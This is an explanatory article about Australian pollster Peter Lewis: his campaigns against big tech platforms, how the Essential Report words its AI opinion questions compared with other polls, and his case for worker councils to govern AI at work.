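# Peter Lewis on Australian public opinion about AI and the politics of technology

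## Peter Lewis's career and his case against the technology platforms

Peter Lewis is an Australian pollster, political strategist and newspaper columnist who writes about who controls technology and who gains from it. He is executive director of Essential, a research and communications company that works for the progressive side of Australian politics. Guardian Australia publishes the company's regular opinion poll, the Essential Report, and Lewis writes a column there interpreting the results. By 2026 artificial intelligence had become one of his main subjects.

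Peter Lewis's views on AI carry weight because he measures what Australians think about it, advises unions, campaigns and political parties on how to talk to them, and argues in public for what governments should do. Combining these roles also creates a difficulty, because he helps produce the poll and has a firm position on its questions. He formed most of that position before ChatGPT existed, during a long quarrel with Google and Facebook.

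### From journalism to Essential

Lewis began as a reporter on The Daily Telegraph, a Sydney tabloid, then became a ministerial adviser and later set up his own consultancy, according to a speaker's biography in WOMADelaide's *Big Tech, data ethics and bias in the age of algorithms*. As an adviser, he worked for Labor. By the early 2000s he was writing opinion pieces about workplace safety and union recruitment. On Line Opinion's author page, *Peter Lewis*, describes his company as running campaigns for unions, environmental groups and other "progressive" organisations.

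Lewis has been turning poll results into political advice since at least 2010. That year he wrote a piece for The Drum, the public broadcaster's opinion site, which Essential Media (2010) reposted. Drawing on that week's Essential Report, he advised Labor to start its recovery by focusing on household bills.

The ACT Legislative Assembly's *Lobbyist Details*, the Canberra region's lobbying register, names two directors of Essential Media Communications Pty Ltd, Essential's full legal name. They are Lewis and Peter Stahel, a former adviser to three Greens senators. The register lists Stahel, but not Lewis, as someone who may lobby there for the company. It lists no clients, so the best guide to them is what Lewis and his associates have disclosed. In an April 2026 column, *I have always seen myself as ‘progressive’*, Lewis included unions, political parties, and climate, First Nations and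 disability causes in his three decades of work. Per Capita's *Rebuilding the Public Square, with Peter Lewis* (2024) adds renewable energy and Yes 23, the campaign for an Indigenous Voice to Parliament that lost the 2023 referendum.

Labor is the most relevant of Essential's clients here. According to a note under the 2026 column, Essential did qualitative research for the party at the 2025 federal election, which involves listening to people at length instead of counting answers. So when Lewis attacks the Labor government over AI, he is attacking a party his own company helped. That is some evidence of his independence, though it hardly makes him a neutral observer of the party's choices.

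### *Webtopia*

Lewis spent most of 2018 writing *Webtopia: The World Wide Wreck of Tech and How to Make the Net Work*, which came out in June 2019. He made no claim to technical expertise. In *Chasing Webtopia*, an essay for the website of his publisher, NewSouth, he described himself as "a subject to technology's march" and said he had started by asking why everything seemed so messed up if the internet was so good. People usually treated each new scandal as a bug in a beautiful system, but Lewis wanted to know whether the scandals were features of it.

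The book tells the story of his generation in four acts: life before the web, what people expected of it, what it became, and what it could still be. People expected the web to flatten hierarchies, set off a burst of creativity and bring strangers together. Lewis recalls imagining a revived United Nations leading the world on climate change while the nation-state withered away. Dominic Kelly (2019) quotes this passage in *The tech god that failed*, his review for Inside Story, and asks, "Did Lewis really believe in such nonsense?"

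Lewis argues that a handful of global corporations then captured a system its designers had meant to be open and collaborative, and that these companies make their money by collecting and exploiting personal data. He gave a fuller account four years later in Per Capita's *The Centre of the Public Square* (2023), the launch statement for a project described below. A platform profits from holding a user's attention because every extra minute yields more data about that user's behaviour, which the platform can repackage and sell to the highest bidder. Exciting people, angering them and confirming what they already believe are proven ways of holding attention. On this account, division follows from the way the company earns its money, even if nobody there wants a divided country, and this is what Lewis means by a feature.

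Lewis's long and varied list of harms includes the hacking and fake news around Donald Trump's election in 2016, the lack of agreed facts on climate change, tax avoidance by technology companies, jobs lost to automation, families split up by screens, and overload. Between the final proofs and publication he added the Christchurch massacre, which the killer had streamed live on Facebook. The advertising model explains fake news and the live-streamed murders far better than it explains tax avoidance or automation. Those two would trouble Lewis even if Facebook charged a subscription. His case against the platforms was always partly about work and concentrated wealth, and that part needed little change when AI arrived.

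Lewis's proposed remedies are the weakest part of his case. He saw a role for government in addressing the companies' market dominance, but he called the book "more a call for all of us to be mindful". He wanted users to demand respect for their data, protect their children from marketers and log off for a while. The publisher's summary of Lewis's *Webtopia* goes further, saying that technology itself is not the problem: "We are." Kelly found no workable proposals among these and thought Lewis contradicted himself by asking individuals to take responsibility for a system in which they had little power.

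Kelly was right about that, because asking each user to show more self-control will not get far if companies design their feeds to defeat it. Lewis seems to have partly recognised this. In the NewSouth essay he wrote that he understood the feelings of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early 19th century, and wanted to find a way of breaking the machines himself, "even if it's ultimately a futile act". Within months of publication he had turned from advising users to lobbying governments.

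### The Centre for Responsible Technology

On 20 November 2019 the Australia Institute, a Canberra think tank, launched its Centre for Responsible Technology with Lewis in charge. The institute's *The People vs Tech* advertised the launch as a "Politics in the Pub" evening. Lewis kept his job at Essential. The institute gave the Centre four initial subjects: raising children in a digital world, responsible use of data by organisations, the effect of AI on Australian jobs, and "rebuilding the public square". Lewis said at the time that digital disruption rested on an assumption "that technological change is self-evidently good".

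Its largest campaign was for the news media bargaining code, which was meant to make Google and Facebook pay publishers for news. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) wrote the draft. Its chair, quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 48, 2020–21*, said the aim was to correct "a clear and significant bargaining imbalance". Publishers and platforms would negotiate a price, and if they could not agree, an arbitrator would choose the more reasonable offer.

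In its submission on the draft, summarised in the Australia Institute's *Media Decline Amid Growing Power of Big Tech*, the Centre argued that the code should be compulsory because talks on a voluntary one had made no progress. It asked the government to include the public broadcasters, the ABC and SBS, and to consider a levy on the platforms' revenue to fund public-interest journalism. Lewis pointed to more than 5,000 media jobs lost in a decade. The bill that the conservative Morrison government brought to Parliament in late 2020 included both broadcasters. In the Australia Institute's *Statement on News Media Bargaining Code*, Lewis called for support from every party, and the Centre prepared a full-page newspaper advertisement to answer the platforms' campaign.

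Facebook responded in February 2021 by blocking news in Australia. The block also took down charity, helpline and other public-interest pages. Lewis called it "a show of strength" in the BBC's *Facebook Australia news ban a 'bolt from the blue'*. He wanted governments, businesses and charities to consider withdrawing their advertising until Facebook restored news. In the Australia Institute's *Call for National Facebook Advertising Suspension Until News is Restored*, the Centre estimated that the federal government alone spent around A$20 million a year on Facebook, which had Australian advertising revenue of roughly A$896 million in 2020.

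The standoff ended in a compromise: Facebook would restore news and avoid the code for the time being, provided it signed enough private deals with publishers. Beard (2021) noted in *Who’s to blame for Facebook’s news ban?* that the company also kept the right to remove news again. In the Australia Institute's *Bargaining Code a Welcome First Step in Regulating Big Tech*, Lewis welcomed the law as one part of a larger set of reforms but worried about smaller publishers. His concern was justified, as Facebook soon refused to deal with SBS and with The Conversation, a news site written by academics, and the Centre asked the government to bring the company under the code.

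In *Is Australia’s News Media Bargaining Code a Model for Saving Journalism?*, Molitorisz and Attard, of the University of Technology Sydney, put the payments from Google and Facebook's parent company, Meta, at almost A$250 million a year. They write that Meta then declined to renew its deals, worth an estimated A$70 million a year, and that in June 2024 the largest Australian news companies blamed that decision for widespread job cuts. The code worked as a threat, which weakened once a platform decided it could do without news. Lewis campaigned for platforms to pay news publishers while he was a columnist for one, Guardian Australia. Kelly had already complained that *Webtopia* accepted that outlet's account of itself uncritically.

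The COVIDSafe campaign was smaller and targeted a government instead of a company. In the weeks before the contact-tracing app was released, the Centre joined the Human Rights Law Centre, Digital Rights Watch and Access Now in a letter to the health minister, Greg Hunt. The groups asked what data the government's pandemic apps would collect and wanted any surveillance to end with the crisis. In the Human Rights Law Centre's *Greater transparency needed around Federal Government’s new COVID 19 phone app*, Lewis called for proof that the technology worked, "guard rails and red lines" on its use, and an end date. He said earlier crises had shown that surveillance becomes embedded and "the technology cannot be unlearned".

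The government launched COVIDSafe on 26 April 2020, and Parliament passed a privacy law for it the following month (Thomson Reuters, *Parliament Passes COVIDSafe Privacy Legislation*, 2020). According to a briefing note by Digital Rights Watch (2020), several expert bodies, including the Australian Human Rights Commission, judged the law's protections sufficient. The campaigners therefore got a good part of what they wanted on privacy, though it is hard to say how far their letter was responsible. The app failed the other test, as Selby (2021) found that public health officials made little use of it and that the health department admitted to a Senate hearing that the app had detected no new contacts in 2021.

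Lewis's worry that surveillance would spread beyond its original purpose found some support elsewhere. Police in several states reportedly accessed records from separate COVID check-in apps for routine law enforcement. The Centre cited those reports when it warned state governments against using facial recognition to supervise people in home quarantine.

The Centre was working on AI policy well before the chatbots. In response to a discussion paper from the Human Rights Commission, it asked for a process to prevent discrimination by AI, an impact statement before any new system went live, and a named person accountable for each automated decision. It also backed a moratorium on facial recognition until those safeguards existed. In the Australia Institute's *Stronger Controls Around Artificial Intelligence Needed*, Lewis gave the example of Robodebt, the automated government scheme that had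 wrongly raised debts against welfare recipients. He argued that proper scrutiny would have shown that the scheme was aimed at vulnerable people who had no clear way to seek redress. In May 2021 he joined Edward Santow, the human rights commissioner behind the discussion paper, for a webinar on whether Australia could "chart a different course on AI" (transcript in the Australia Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

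Little of this became law quickly. On 28 January 2022, Lewis (2022) complained to a parliamentary inquiry into social media that much of the thinking was finished and "awaiting government action". The bargaining code had passed, but it was only one of 23 recommendations from the ACCC, and the others were moving slowly. Santow's report on AI and human rights still had no formal response. Lewis suggested that committee members cross out "social media" wherever they read it and write "advertising monopoly" instead. They would then see harmful content as a product of the business, and might feel obliged to disrupt that business instead of policing individual posts.

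### Rebuilding the public square

His third point to the inquiry was that Australia should start imagining alternatives to the platforms. He had edited a collection of essays on the same subject, *The Public Square Project* (Lewis and Guiao, 2021), with Jordan Guiao, a colleague at the Centre who had run social media for the ABC and SBS. *The Public Square Project* took the Facebook news ban as its starting point. Australia had let a private company become its main place for public discussion, they argued, and the company had shown that it could close that place overnight. Lewis and Guiao wanted new digital spaces that served the public interest.

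Lewis and Jordan Guiao did not object to data collection itself. In *Read a Q&A with Peter Lewis and Jordan Guiao* (2021), an interview with the bookseller Booktopia, they accepted that contact tracing had critical health benefits, but asked that the data expire and that nobody use it for another purpose. Their approach is much more practical than logging off, but it leaves open who would pay for a public platform and why people would leave Facebook for it.

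The Centre for Responsible Technology has since closed, and the Australia Institute now marks it "defunct". In late 2023 Lewis started a successor, the Centre of the Public Square, with another think tank, Per Capita. He signed its launch statement that December as "Convenor". By July 2024 Per Capita was calling him the Centre's founder and convenor, and he had joined Per Capita's board. Per Capita's undated profile, *Peter Lewis*, calls him a "fellow" of the Centre.

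The new body's tasks were to press for policy on data and on the rights of workers, consumers and citizens, to run trials of better ways for citizens to take part in public life, and to build a lasting community of people who wanted to take part. Its first trial, with the Australian Disability Dialogue, brought together academics, families and people who use the National Disability Insurance Scheme. In September 2024 it launched a campaign for privacy reform at a live online briefing, Per Capita's *Privacy Now!* (2024), where the speakers included the privacy commissioner, Carly Kind.

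In the launch statement, Lewis also blamed the platforms for the defeat of the Voice referendum, writing that algorithms that favoured division had left a community consensus "impotent". He offered no evidence, and he had worked for the Yes side. Voters had other reasons to vote no, and his explanation needs some way to separate the effect of those reasons from that of the algorithms.

Lewis launched the Civility Manifesto in Melbourne on 17 July 2024, extending his criticism beyond technology companies. According to Per Capita's summary, he argued that media, politics and the platforms had together created a public debate that was driven by conflict and pushed truth and context aside. He proposed limits on the power of Big Tech, privacy reform, and forms of civic engagement that start from what people have in common and give them real power. Lewis also has a stake in the last proposal, as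 the founder of Civility, a platform that hosts collaborative engagement for advocacy campaigns.

The longest-lasting of these ventures is the podcast *Burning Platforms*, which began under the old Centre on 5 October 2021 with an episode on algorithms in welfare and planning. Its regular panel was Lewis, Lizzie O'Shea of Digital Rights Watch, and Dan Stinton, then managing director of Guardian Australia. The podcast outlasted the Centre and moved to Per Capita. By the spring of 2026 it was coming out about once a week and was mostly about AI. Episodes listed on Per Capita's *Burning Platforms* page between September and November cover the breach of a Medicare data portal by OpenAI's agents, the case for an AI pause, and the stock market float of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

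Lewis sees AI as a continuation of the same problem. His April 2026 column describes it as something that has emerged from the platforms' "broken model", with the same surveillance and manipulation and a new power to replace human thought. He asks for guardrails and red lines, as he did in 2020, when the worry was a phone app. He does not want governments to wait before acting on AI, a lesson he seems to have drawn from the years in between. Governments had waited to see what social media would become, and by the time they acted the companies were rich enough to switch off a country's news.

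## What the Essential Report has found about Australians and AI

When Lewis argues for controls on AI, he usually shows a chart from his own poll. The Essential Report has included questions about AI since at least June 2023, and respondents tend to express worry. The reliability of the results depends partly on who fills in the survey, but more on how Essential words the questions.

### How Essential makes the poll

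Essential Research, the company's polling arm, publishes its questionnaires along with a page of technical detail. Its *Essential Report Omnibus Poll* (2026), the July edition, describes a survey run entirely online. PureProfile, an outside firm, supplies the respondents from a panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys, so they are not a random sample of the population. Essential sets quotas for age, gender and location and fills them until it has a little over 1,000 adults.

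Essential Research has changed the supplier of its survey sample twice since early 2025. It was buying from Qualtrics in February 2025 and, according to its July 2025 statement, from QuestionPro that month. Different panels can attract different sorts of people, so a shift of two or three points across one of these changes may not mean that anyone changed their mind. The poll also went from fortnightly to roughly monthly after the May 2025 election.

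Essential then weights the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample matches official figures for the population. It weights by age, gender, location, education and vote at the last federal election. In May 2024 it was not yet weighting by education.

Weighting makes a sample more representative but less precise. Suppose a pollster interviews 100 people and has to count half of them at 1.5 and the other half at 0.5. Pollsters usually calculate the effective sample size by dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 10,000 ÷ 125 = 80. The 100 interviews are only as informative as 80 that needed no weighting. Pollsters call the ratio of the effective sample size to the actual one, here 80%, the weighting efficiency.

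In August 2025 Essential interviewed 1,034 people, and 54% of them wanted more regulation of AI. Essential reports an effective sample of 878 after weighting, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 51% to 57%, a narrow majority.

Neither margin allows for bias in who joins a panel. People who sign up for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and politics, or they may have seen more of what AI gets wrong. Weighting by age and past vote corrects for neither possibility, and it is hard to tell in which direction the results would be biased.

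Essential's samples also need more correction than they used to. In 2021 the weighting efficiency was 90% or higher in every poll but one, which deliberately oversampled two states. In July 2026 it was 76%, the lowest since 2021, so 1,060 interviews gave only as much statistical precision as 802 unweighted ones. Weighting by education may account for some of the drop.

### The AI questions, 2023 to 2026

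Essential Report's *Technology*, an index of past questions, lists three on AI from June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT came out. They covered the impact of AI, how to regulate it, and whether to ban high-risk uses. A year later Essential asked about businesses' use of AI, and the topics have kept changing since. Essential Report's *AI* lists ten questions from June 2024 to November 2025. Only one of them, on opportunities and risks, includes a trend, which makes it hard to use the poll as a record of changing opinion.

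In May 2025, Essential repeated its trend question, which asks people which statement is closest to their view of "the introduction of artificial intelligence into workplaces, society and everyday life". It also asked about "how AI will mostly be used in the workplace moving forward". In *How Can Australians Ensure AI Delivers on Its Hype?*, Lewis (2025) reported that concern about the risks had risen as more people took up tools such as ChatGPT, and that most Australians expected AI at work to lead to cost-cutting rather than a shared benefit.

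He presents the rise in concern as though using AI had made people warier, but a national rise in both use and concern can't establish that. The people who grew more worried may have only read about chatbots and never used one. To find out, Essential would have to compare users with non-users, or survey the same people again later. It asked about generative AI use in November 2025, so it could at least make the comparison.

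The August 2025 poll came a week after the government's economic roundtable, while ministers were disputing whether AI needed its own act of parliament. According to The Guardian's *Guardian Essential poll* (2025), 54% wanted more regulation of AI, 48% wanted the same for childcare and 44% for social media. But on regulation in general, only 21% thought Australia had too little, while half thought the balance was right and 29% thought there was too much.

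These answers are compatible, because "regulation" on its own suggests paperwork, while people asked about regulating childcare are likely to think of a child coming to harm. Every area in the Guardian's report scored more than twice the general figure, so naming an area probably accounts for a good part of AI's 54%. But AI also had a lead of six points over childcare and ten over social media, which the government was already preparing to ban for under-16s. Chance would not readily produce either lead in a sample of this size, and the leads are better evidence of unusual public concern about AI than the bare majority is.

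The highest figure comes from the Essential Report (2025) for November, in which 67% of the 1,020 people surveyed were concerned about the development of self-aware AI. The figure almost certainly comes from a question on existential threats, which Essential also files under climate change and pandemics, so people probably saw self-aware AI in a list of possible disasters. Someone can be concerned about self-aware AI without thinking it likely, and their answer is little evidence of how they regard the AI in their phone or office.

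The 67%, the most striking AI result from Lewis's poll, is also awkward for him because it measures the fear he thinks AI companies prefer to discuss. In his June column he had complained that they like to keep attention on the danger of a sentient machine, because it advertises the power of their products and pushes the discussion of harm into the future.

In December 2025 Essential surveyed 1,030 people and again asked about concern, but the questions in the two months were different. In the December questionnaire, Essential Research's *Essential Report Omnibus Poll* (2025), Essential asked how concerned people were about four "potential impacts of AI on children": that AI burns energy and resources, replaces jobs "with an inferior product", undermines creative industries, and "suggests that good things appear by magic". The questionnaire has no item on self-aware AI.

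This is a poor question. All four items are criticisms, and the one about jobs assumes that the machine does worse work. The four possible answers run from "not concerned at all" to "very concerned", with no option for people who are unsure. Most of the items also have little to do with children. Lewis (2025) printed the question without the words "on children" in *Albanese's Approach to Social Media and AI*, and introduced it by writing that "the public seems more concerned than the government about these risks".

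In a better question from the same survey, Essential asked whether people felt optimistic or pessimistic that Australia could manage the "safe and fair introduction of AI", and offered a neutral answer. It asked the same about issues such as housing and climate change. Lewis did not use the AI question in the column.

AI then became a smaller part of the poll for a while. In May 2026 Essential Research asked whether the government should regulate companies like Meta, TikTok and Google more or less, but asked nothing about AI. In July it asked two questions about data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. The first was whether people would support or oppose a new one in their local area. In the second, people ranked their worries about it, including water supply, electricity prices and "general concerns about the growth of AI". Both questions are much fairer than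 the December one. The first has a midpoint and an "unsure" option, and the second lets people say they have no particular worry.

### The Santa question

In Lewis's December poll, Essential also asked a joke question just before the AI one, with the same answer options. It was about how concerned people were about four potential impacts of "the Santa tradition" on children: that it involves lying to them, promotes consumption as a source of happiness, undermines the religious meaning of Christmas, and suggests that good things appear "by magic".

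Presumably few Australians worried about Santa before the survey, but by Lewis's account the question drew some concern. He reported that Santa's brand had "its own issues" and joked that Santa's deceits and godlessness might be catching up with him. When a question supplies the worry and asks only how strongly people feel it, people will express some concern about almost anything. Some respondents are being polite, and others are reacting to an idea they have just encountered.

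That makes Santa a rough control for the AI result. The item about magic has nearly the same wording in both lists, so subtracting the Santa answer from the AI answer would remove much of the concern produced by the format itself and give a fairer estimate of concern about AI. Lewis reported both sets of answers in one column but didn't make this comparison. He called the Santa question "highly indulgent" and used it to argue that Christmas teaches people to believe in magic, which makes them easy for the technology industry to fool.

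The control is far from perfect because the questionnaire asks about Santa first, which may lead people to judge AI more lightly or more harshly than they otherwise would. Pollsters avoid this by giving each version to a random half of the sample. Essential did so in May 2024, when it asked one half which party they trusted to deal with crime and the other half which party they trusted to create a safe community. A similar split on AI, with a list of harms for one half and a list of harms and benefits for the other, would do much to show how the wording affects the answers.

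### How other polls compare

Other pollsters have asked Australians simpler questions that don't list harms. The Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney, asks whether the potential benefits of AI to society outweigh the risks or the risks outweigh the benefits. Its *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who said the risks outweigh the benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, while the share who said the benefits outweigh the risks fell from 45% to 34%.

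The polling company Roy Morgan found much the same with a different question and method, surveying 3,543 people by text message in October 2025. Sixty-five per cent thought AI created more problems than it solved, up eight points since 2023, and 35% thought it solved more than it created (*Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves*, 2025).

In February 2026 the Safe AI Campaign, backed by the philanthropic Minderoo Foundation, published a lower figure in *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), with 46% saying the risks outweigh the benefits. The campaign's summary called this "most" Australians, though it is less than half.

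The 18-point gap between the Safe AI Campaign and Lowy results, from the same year and on nearly the same subject, is far too wide to be sampling error. The most likely cause is the difference in answer options. Lowy's respondents had to pick a side or decline to answer, and hardly any declined. When a survey offers another option, many people choose it. In ANU Reporter's *Australians sceptical when it comes to future of AI*, an account of research at the Australian National University, 34.4% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, 20% were more excited than concerned, and 45.4% were equally excited and concerned.

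Excluding that middle group, 63% of respondents were on the worried side, close to what Lowy and Roy Morgan get by making people choose. The match may be partly luck, since the questions differ. But it suggests that the same public opinion can produce a poll with two-thirds against AI or one with one-third against it, depending on whether people can choose a middle option. Many of the people in Lowy's 64% probably have mixed feelings and lean towards worry when they have to pick a side.

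The pattern also holds in the United States. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found that negative responses outnumbered positive ones in all of them, though the size of the negative group varied with the wording. In a Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer.

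Questions about catastrophe vary even more. *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, a survey from early 2024, found that eight in ten agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only a quarter of Roy Morgan's respondents thought AI posed a risk of human extinction within twenty years. These results are compatible, because people can want a government to guard against something they think improbable, and agreeing requires nothing of them. Essential's 67% is more like the first result, as is the finding in Startup Daily's *Around 3 in every four Australians see AI has a threat* (2025), which is based on surveys by the university's National Security College. Respondents rated 15 threats, and AI attacks on people and business ranked in the top five when the researchers combined "major" and "moderate" ratings.

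Pollsters also disagree about who is worried. In *Artificial intelligence majority say risks outweigh benefits*, Lyons-Jones, who runs the Lowy poll, found the same pattern at every age, education and income level. Roy Morgan found more scepticism among women, older people and those outside the cities. But the polls all agree on the direction of opinion. Lowy and Roy Morgan each repeated their question after two years, and both found that opinion had become more negative. This supports Lewis's claim that concern is rising, which would be shaky if it rested on Essential alone.

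### A pollster who argues from his own poll

Lewis runs the company that writes the questions, and he bases arguments on the answers. The note under his columns discloses the work for Labor. Essential also publishes its questionnaires, so readers can see that the December question was about children and listed nothing good about AI.

Essential's disclosure about its surveys has gaps. Mental Health Australia's *A public mandate for mental health action* (2026), which Essential prepared for the advocacy group, uses data from Essential's monthly omnibus, a survey with questions on many subjects. Its dates, 1,060 respondents and effective sample match those of the July Essential Report, which lists the commissioning client as "n/a". The published July questionnaire has several questions on health but none specifically on mental health. Readers can't tell whether respondents also answered questions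 for clients, or where those questions came in the survey. This probably made no difference to the answers on data centres, but it would matter if a client with an interest in AI paid for questions just before the ones Lewis writes about.

The comparison gives only limited evidence that an advocate's poll will exaggerate support for the cause. The Safe AI Campaign wants regulation as much as Lewis does, but its 46% is well below the figures from Lowy and Roy Morgan, neither of which was campaigning for AI rules. The answer options seem to matter more than the sponsor's wishes. Lewis's influence shows more in which subjects the poll covers and which results appear in his column. His weakest evidence is the December list of harms, and independent polls can't corroborate it because nobody else asked that question.

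Agreement among pollsters also doesn't show how much regulation people want, since "more" could mean a labelling rule or a ban. Minderoo Foundation's *AI* (2025) reports on six online focus groups whose members chose the middle of three approaches to regulation. Few people follow the policy closely. The Safe AI Campaign found that only 9% had heard of the government's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. The 54% is therefore weak evidence of support for a detailed programme.

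These polls also don't show that AI changes votes. In December 2025 Essential asked whether Pauline Hanson wearing a burqa in parliament made people more or less likely to vote for her party, One Nation, but it asked nothing similar about AI. The July 2026 survey came closer by making people pick their three most important issues from a list of ten, which included "managing technology change and AI" alongside the cost of living, health and crime. Essential asks the same people how they would vote, so it could check whether those who rank AI highly are moving between parties. But if one person in ten put AI in their top three, the effective sample would be only about 80 and the margin of error about 11 points.

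## His argument that workers and citizens should govern AI

Lewis wants the people who have to work and live with AI to help govern it. He made the case in a run of Guardian columns between June 2025 and April 2026, though never all of it in one place. Put together, it goes like this:

1. The companies building AI are the ones that built social media, or behave like them, and they have not earned the public's trust.
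2. What AI does to work and public life depends on who controls it. Nothing in the technology settles that in advance.
3. Australians elect a parliament every three years, which is too slow a check on products that change every few weeks.
4. Workers and citizens therefore need a permanent say in how organisations use AI, including the power to rule some uses out.

Lewis is right that Meta and Google are in both social media and AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic became known without running a social network. His argument could still hold, because a company with no past in social media may have different interests from a nurse or a shop assistant. His point about elections doesn't support his argument enough. Parliaments pass laws between elections and regulators work every day, so slow elections are as good a reason to fund a strong regulator as to set up a citizens' assembly.

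### The Luddites and the Accord

Lewis (2025), in *How can Australians make sure AI delivers on its hype?*, complained that people who back AI regulation feel they must first say they aren't Luddites. Drawing on Brian Merchant's book *Blood in the Machine*, he recounted how the Luddites, textile workers in northern England, asked factory owners to share the gains from machines that were replacing skilled, well-paid work. The owners refused, and for five years the workers broke machines and burned factories. The government sent in troops, outlawed the workers' association, and executed many of the rebels or transported them to Australia.

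In Lewis's account, the Luddites lost, but the workers' organisations that came after them won the laws that civilised industrial employers. This history supports unions and legislation far better than it supports breaking machines. In June 2025, Lewis used it to argue only for "a seat at the table", with a right for workers to guide how their employers use AI and to enforce limits on it.

Lewis added an economic argument from Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who had recently won the Nobel prize in economics. He read them as saying that productivity comes from giving workers new tools, connections and markets. He called the stocking frame and the spinning jenny "crudely extractive", and credited the steam engine with opening up two centuries of prosperity. That division is too neat, since steam also drove the power looms that ruined handloom weavers. The same machine could be extractive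 or bring prosperity, depending on who owned it and what they wanted, and this supports Lewis's point about power better than his contrast between machines.

Lewis cites the Accord as a precedent for sharing the gains. Under it, unions accepted wage restraint and Labor governments delivered social benefits such as Medicare and universal superannuation. He credits it with Australia's last great surge in productivity, but its contribution is hard to isolate because Labor was also joining global currency markets, removing tariffs and privatising services. Lewis recalled all of this in April 2026, along with "the human cost of whole industries being obliterated".

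The Accord was also a trade in which unions could offer to give up wage claims, and they had enough members to make that promise valuable. Lewis does not say what workers would give up in return for control over AI, and he accepts that union membership has declined. His closest answer is that AI depends on what workers know. He argues that its value will come from feedback between makers and users, and that people give better feedback when they trust the makers and share the benefits.

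### Worker councils and the research behind them

In *Can AI deliver economic nirvana?* (The Guardian, August 2025), published before the treasurer's economic roundtable, Lewis suggested extending employers' existing duty of care under workplace safety law to new technology. An employer would have to show that workers had tested the system, suggested changes and guardrails, and had a chance to enforce red lines. Workers would do this through representative "worker councils", which would receive information about the system and monitor its use over time. Unionised workplaces could use their existing consultation, but elsewhere employers or industry bodies would have to set up the councils.

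This is his best practical idea. Parliament would not need to foresee every use of AI, and an employer who ignored the staff would be exposed when something went wrong. But Lewis does not say who decides when a council and an employer disagree. He thought the veto that the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) was asking for was not ambitious enough, yet he assured employers that involving workers "is not about giving up power". If a council can enforce a red line against an employer's wishes, the employer has given up some power. In a workplace with no union, the employer might also design the body that is supposed to check its decisions.

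As evidence, Lewis wrote that the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney had "tested Acemoglu's theory with stark results". The institute commissioned the study, and Lewis's company, Essential, carried it out. Lewis did not mention Essential's role in the column, and the note beneath it discloses the company's work for Labor and the Guardian but not for the university. The Human Technology Institute's *Invisible Bystanders* (2024) lists two contacts, Alissa Clement at Essential and Llewellyn Spink at the university.

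Essential first interviewed 12 union representatives and workers. It then ran online discussion groups for about two weeks with 82 nurses, retail workers and federal public servants, who kept a journal of any AI they came across on shift. Finally, it brought back 39 of them who had offered particularly interesting views for live discussions.

Many participants could not tell AI from a barcode scanner or a swipe card. They were keen on tools that would cut their paperwork, but wanted a human to be accountable for decisions about patient care, welfare payments and shoppers who need extra help. They heard about new systems "either by edict or rumour". The researchers suggested industry-wide AI workers councils and duties on employers modelled on safety law. Lewis's August plan was therefore largely the one his company had helped produce 15 months earlier.

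The study is good evidence of how people in three kinds of job think about AI when they have time to consider it. It did not test a theory of productivity, because it didn't measure output or compare workplaces that had consulted their staff with workplaces that hadn't. Most participants came to believe that AI can affect health and safety at work, but the materials may have pushed them towards that view. In one scenario for nurses, an algorithm trained on poor data rates an Indigenous man as a moderate risk, and he collapses within 15 minutes and cannot be revived.

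Not all the workers interviewed shared Lewis's main worry. Most nurses and public servants did not see AI as an immediate threat to their own jobs, though retail workers were more concerned. One interviewee from nursing doubted that any nurse was "being kept up at night worrying about AI" when they faced abuse, assaults and short staffing.

The complaint about consultation has reached the widest audience. In Parliament of Australia's *Additional challenges*, a parliamentary committee quoted a worker from the study who said of managers, "They make the decision for us". Essential and the institute then studied consumers as well as workers in Human Technology Institute's *Disconnected AI* (2025), and found that most did not trust organisations to meet their expectations about AI.

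### What unions have asked for

Unions want many of the same things as Lewis, and have been more specific about who would enforce them. In *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* (July 2025), the union body ACTU proposed that employers reach an agreement with their workforce before introducing AI, with guarantees on job security, retraining and privacy. A new national authority and an AI act would back the agreements. The Minerals Council of Australia, the mining industry's lobby group, attacked the plan in *Proposals to use AI to expand union control in the workplace* (2025), objecting to a worker veto, among other things.

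The retail union and the John Curtin Research Centre, a Labor-leaning think tank, made a narrower proposal. In *For All of Us*, Dyrenfurth, Whitworth and Meagher (2026) proposed an expert panel on AI inside the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. The panel, which has no equivalent in Lewis's plan, would set standards, and employers would have to consult staff and provide human review wherever AI materially affected working conditions. They also use the Hawke and Keating governments as their model, while conceding that some workers were left behind. But in *Our AI bosses must respect human laws and dignity*, they praised the government for rejecting a separate legal system for AI, a decision Lewis has criticised.

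By September 2026 the ACTU wanted AI regulated well beyond the workplace. In *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*, its new secretary, Donnelly (2026), called for developers to need a licence to sell AI models in Australia, submit to regular safety audits and report major incidents. The regulator could ban an unsafe model as a last resort. A workplace council could not do any of this, because nurses can judge whether a system suits their ward but cannot audit the model underneath it. McNamara (2026), in *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout*, reported that the Australian Services Union told a parliamentary committee the following month that the rollout of AI was "uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric".

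The government has moved partway towards Lewis's position. In April 2026 the workplace minister, Amanda Rishworth, announced a forum of ministers, unions and employers, which looks a little like the Accord, but HR Leader quoted her as saying that this three-way arrangement "does not, and should not, involve a right of veto". Lewis's approach through safety law has made more progress. In October a review of workplace safety recommended new protections from AI and surveillance, according to the ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026).

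### Citizens, cars and medicines

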